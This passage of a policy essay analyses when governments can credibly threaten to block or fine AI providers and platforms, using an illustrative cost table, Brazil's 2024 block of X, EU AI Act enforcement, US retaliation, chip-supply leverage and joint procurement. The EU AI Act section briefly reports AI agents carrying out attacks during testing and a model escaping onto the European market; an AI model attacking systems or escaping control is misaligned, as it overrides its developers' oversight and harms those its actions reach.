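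The company would rather leave if the first condition fails. If the second fails, it can guess that the government will back down. The numbers in these examples are invented.

| Illustration | Company's loss if blocked | Cost of complying | State's gain from compliance | State's loss from blocking | Retaliation | Does the threat work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | 100 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 0 | Yes |
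| AI | 300 | 30 | 40 | 200 | 0 | No |
| Platform, with retaliation | 100 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 30 | No |

The AI provider has three times as much to lose as the platform. But hospitals and insurers in the host state depend on the provider's model, and the provider can work out that the government would lose 200 to gain 40. In the third row, retaliation raises the state's total loss to 50, which is also more than the gain of 40.

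Retaliation is seldom certain. If the government in the third row thinks there is only an even chance of retaliation, the expected cost is 35 and its threat is believable again. A home state that has carried out its threats before is more likely to be believed, so it can protect its companies by threatening less retaliation.

A block can also be short. Suppose the losses in the AI row are for a whole year and build up evenly. After seven weeks the provider would have lost about 40, more than it would lose by complying, and the state about 27, less than it stands to gain. A threat to block for seven weeks could then work even if a threat to block for a year would not. But if hospitals had no backup, most of the harm would come in the first few days, so even a short block would do too much harm.

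Fines avoid this problem because the service keeps running and the state receives money. Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to European regulation, quotes France's Europe minister calling a prospective fine on Google "a new revenue stream". But a company with no staff or assets in the country can refuse to pay, and the government must then decide whether to block its service after all.

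### Brazil's block of X

In August 2024 X closed its Brazilian office rather than obey orders from Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes to remove accounts he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. On 30 August Moraes ordered internet companies to block the platform. X returned on 8 October, after blocking the accounts, paying about $5 million in fines and appointing a legal representative. Alberto Alemanno, who teaches European law at HEC Paris, told IEP Bocconi that the EU could treat this as a precedent. He said the block lasted 24 hours, but it lasted more than five weeks.

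Both conditions held. X had around 20 million users in Brazil, and complying required little of the company. Brazilians lost a place to talk, but many of them moved to Bluesky, and hospital care was not disrupted. The decision also lay with a judge, who did not have to face voters annoyed about losing their accounts.

In July 2025 President Trump retaliated with an additional 40% tariff on many Brazilian goods, citing both the prosecution of his ally Jair Bolsonaro and Brazil's treatment of American technology companies. If Brazil blocked an American AI provider now, it would also have to consider the risk to its supply of advanced chips, because sellers need American licences for them.

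Uruguay could hardly have done the same. It has less than 2% of Brazil's population, so if revenue follows population, the platform's loss in the first row would fall from 100 to under 2. The cost of complying would not fall nearly as much, because other governments would be encouraged to ask for the same concession. A small country may also lose more from a block. Takhshid cites a report that nearly 97% of internet users in the Philippines went online through Facebook, so blocking it there would have come close to blocking the internet.

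Small countries can sometimes get a company's attention this way. When Sri Lanka blocked Facebook during anti-Muslim riots in 2018, officials said the company's representatives finally got in touch. Getting a company to change its policy is harder. Some governments can't make even this threat. *Governing the Global Public Square* (Hamilton, 2021) cites South Sudan as a state that may lack the capacity to regulate platforms at all.

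### Europe's powers over AI

The EU has a larger market than Brazil and a law written for AI. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), all of these providers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyber attacks and loss of control.

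The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

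So far the European Commission has mostly asked for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) dates them to 29 August. One set concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in an interview reported in dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

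The first legal difficulty is whether the AI Act covers the attacks that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents carried out during testing. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the law does not apply during testing but does apply once a model escapes and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. If a court disagreed with the official, the AI Office would have no power over some of the most alarming incidents so far.

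In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging European leaders to go beyond questions to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. By the start of December, the Commission had not announced any fine or restriction on a general-purpose model under these powers.

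The powers may have some effect even when unused, because a company has more reason to call a regulator that can fine it. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the July incidents before making the incidents public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Australia waited weeks to hear about the Medicare breach. The incidents were different, so the comparison proves little.

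The AI Office is small for this job. Of its 140 staff, 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of european commissions ai office*. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

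The EU has also postponed the law's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The delay does not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. But job applicants screened by AI must wait another sixteen months for the protection these duties would give them.

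### Narrow bans and short blocks

A ban is most credible when the country imposing it would lose little. On 2 December 2026 the EU prohibited AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On the same day the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping such apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). No European hospital depends on these apps, so states lose almost nothing by banning them.

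At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT, a general-purpose service, unavailable in Italy. OpenAI restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. The changes were cheap, and OpenAI wanted to keep its European customers. ChatGPT was only four months old, so Italy lost little by going without it for a month.

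The same authority restricted DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, after the Chinese company said it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek had little Italian revenue to protect. Italians could also still download its open-weight models, so the restriction inconvenienced them less but was also less effective.

### American retaliation

The EU's dispute with Washington over platforms shows how the third row of the table might work. On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for the largest platforms. Just over half of the fine was for favouring Google's own services in search results, and the rest was for stopping app developers from steering users to cheaper offers elsewhere. The next day Trump promised an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows tariffs against foreign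 practices that the United States considers discriminatory. Geo News' *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine* (2026) reports that his trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had already warned of a "real risk" to stable trade.

An agreement from the previous year had capped American tariffs on most European goods at 15%, so the EU had something to lose. But Mason notes in *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine* that Trump has carried out some of his tariff threats and retreated from others. Four months later, Townhall was still urging him to open the investigation formally, which suggests he had not done so. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *USTR Proposes Additional Section 301 Tariffs On 13 Countries* (2026), the new Section 301 tariffs that the United States proposed in November concern excess industrial capacity, not digital rules.

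The pressure has continued, however. In November the president of the European Council, António Costa, proposed reviving talks on an EU-wide digital levy to help fund the EU budget. The State Department said it opposed the idea as discriminatory and harmful to consumers, according to LB.ua's *Трамп застеріг ЄС від запровадження загальноєвропейського податку для технологічних гігантів* (2026).

Alemanno believes such pressure works even when no tariff follows. He told IEP Bocconi that Trump's return had "a chilling effect" on the officials responsible for competition and digital policy, and that the EU had tactically delayed a decision in a major Google investigation. He thought the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections might embolden Brussels, but doubted the EU would use its full powers day to day, because it depended too heavily on American technology.

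EU officials have repeatedly said that their digital rules are not aimed at American companies. The rules do apply to others, such as China's ByteDance, which the Commission has placed under the Digital Markets Act. But the law covers companies by size, and most of the largest are American, so American companies can still pay most of the fines under a neutral rule.

It is hard to tell how far the pressure has changed European enforcement, because a decision may be delayed simply because it is difficult. The Google fine was large in euros but was roughly 0.25% of its parent company's annual revenue, when the law allows up to 10%. On 3 December the Commission provisionally found that Meta had not done enough about fraudulent advertisements. WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* puts the maximum fine at 6% of annual revenue, or more than $12 billion. The finding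 is evidence that enforcement continues, though a provisional finding costs the EU much less than a final fine that provokes a tariff.

Retaliation also hurts different people from those the regulation helps. If the EU forced an AI provider to accept inspections, everyone who used the model might be slightly safer. But a retaliatory tariff on cars would make particular workers in Stuttgart lose their jobs, and they would know whom to blame.

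### Machines, chips and memory

A country that wanted something from Facebook could threaten it with the loss of users, advertisers and a local office. AI companies also need specialised hardware, and some of the hardest parts to replace come from American allies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI processors, including Nvidia's. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, make most of the high-bandwidth memory these processors need.

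Using this leverage would hurt the Netherlands as well as other countries. ASML sells its machines to chipmakers, not to OpenAI, so the Netherlands would have to stop deliveries to TSMC or Samsung, which would hurt Taiwan or South Korea first. ASML would lose sales immediately, but the chip shortage would build slowly because the machines already in factories would keep working for some time. The United States could also retaliate by withholding the California-made light sources used in ASML's most advanced machines. So far the Netherlands has used this power mostly as the United States wanted, to keep the best machines out of China.

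Taiwan and South Korea have more immediate leverage because their factories produce new chips every week. But Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter China, and about 28,500 American troops help defend South Korea. If either used its leverage against an AI provider, the harm from American retaliation could far outweigh anything it wanted from the provider.

Customers also look for other suppliers. In 2019 Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers bought mostly from Japanese companies. The factories kept running, South Korea paid for domestic production, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. Replacing ASML, whose machines took decades to develop, would take much longer, but a Dutch embargo would give the United States a strong reason to try.

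Such threats can still change American policy. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks the United States agreed to suspend a rule that had extended American export controls to many more Chinese companies, and China suspended its new controls. China could make that threat because it did not depend on American protection and was ready for a trade war.

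Europe may have other leverage that it has barely explored. Alemanno cites a Jacques Delors Institute study that found 67 products for which the United States gets more than 80% of its imports from the EU. That figure probably overstates the leverage, because the United States may make some of these products itself or be able to do without them.

### Sites, electricity and public contracts

More countries can offer land and electricity. In February 2024 a Chilean environmental court partly annulled the approval of a Google data centre at Cerrillos, near Santiago, and required a new assessment of how climate change would affect the local groundwater. Google withdrew the design and said a new one would use air cooling. Data centres consumed 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and new ones there must provide generation or storage to match their maximum demand and must also develop additional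 renewable supply. Marciniak describes both cases.

Chile and Ireland used this leverage over water and power, but it might not extend to how a model treats Chileans or what it does with their data. A company that dislikes the terms can also build elsewhere. The economist Raymond Vernon observed that a host government's position improves once a foreign company has built its mine or factory, because the company can no longer withdraw its investment. Data centres fit this pattern less well than mines because their processors soon need replacing, and without new ones the host may be left with outdated machines.

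A state can use public procurement as leverage without blocking a service. A health ministry can refuse to buy a model unless the provider allows inspections, keeps a copy of the records in the country and promises a year's notice before withdrawal. If the provider refuses, private users keep the service, and the country loses only what the ministry's second choice does less well. The draft Cloud and AI Development Act would apply a similar approach to cloud services for public bodies across the EU. But Alemanno says that American companies have about 70% of Europe's cloud market and European ones 15%, so for some contracts there may be no good second choice.

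### Whether middle powers can pool their leverage

Takhshid argues that countries in the Global South should not expect much from platforms unless they act together, for example through regional treaties. The first condition explains why. Suppose the loss of 100 in the platform row is split equally among five countries. Each country alone can threaten the platform with a loss of 20, which is less than the 30 that complying would cost, but together they can threaten it with the full 100.

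Retaliation can still break up the group. If the home state imposes tariffs that cost one member 15, that country gains 8 from compliance but loses 4 from the block and 15 from the tariffs, which leaves it 11 worse off. It would do better to drop out. The other four each gain 4, or 16 in total, so they could compensate it and still benefit, but they would have to promise this before the tariffs arrived. If the tariffs cost 30, the member would lose 26, more than the other four could cover with their combined gains.

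The EU comes closest to being such a group. Since 2023 its Anti-Coercion Instrument has allowed it to answer economic pressure on one member with joint restrictions on trade, services or public contracts, but it has not yet done so. Alemanno told IEP Bocconi that the political conditions did not yet seem to be in place, though he could imagine the EU using the instrument after another threat like the one over Greenland.

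Alemanno wants Europe to work with countries such as Canada, Japan, Britain and Norway on common standards, joint purchasing and safeguards against politically motivated cut-offs. He sees a starting point in Canadian prime minister Mark Carney's call for middle powers to cooperate, and in von der Leyen's September invitation for Canada to become an associate member of the EU. He accepts that governments protect their own companies and budgets, and that nobody has settled the legal form of such an association.

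Joint purchasing seems the most realistic part of this plan. Twenty health ministries that all require a year's notice before withdrawal would be harder to refuse than one, and none of them would have to block anything. Pooling the chip supply chain would be much harder. South Korea and Japan already belong to the American-led Pax Silica, and the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would bear most of the losses from an embargo that mostly benefited others. Kenya and Uruguay could contribute little beyond their small markets, so the group would have to choose to protect them.

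### When AI strengthens a host state's position

An AI provider's loss from a block may be smaller than its sales in the country suggest. A platform that loses its Brazilian users cannot show Brazilian advertisements to anyone else, but an AI provider that is short of computing power can sell the capacity freed by a block to customers elsewhere. If it recovered nine-tenths of the 300 in the AI row this way, it would lose only 30. Complying would cost at least that much, so the provider would have little reason to give in.

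The state's loss from blocking a provider depends on what else its people can use. In the AI row, the threat of a block becomes believable once that loss falls from 200 to below 40. Good open-weight models could reduce it that far for routine work, though perhaps not for cyber defence. Tested backups would reduce the country's losses both from blocking a provider and from being cut off by the home state, since those losses are much the same.

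With AI, a host state therefore seems to have the most leverage when it has a large market, can switch providers, makes demands that cost little to meet and faces little retaliation. The EU has a large market and, for many uses, can switch providers. Its demands for documents and safety tests also cost little relative to a frontier developer's sales, but it is vulnerable to retaliation. South Korea has a much smaller market but supplies parts that providers need, though it could hardly risk threatening to withhold them.

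AI probably weakens the threat to block for most other countries, and weakens it further as they come to depend on it more. Italy could do without ChatGPT for a month in 2023. If its hospitals came to use a single American model for prescriptions and discharge letters, a one-month block could endanger patients. The health ministry would get better terms by asking for inspections and a backup before it signed the contract than by threatening a block later.
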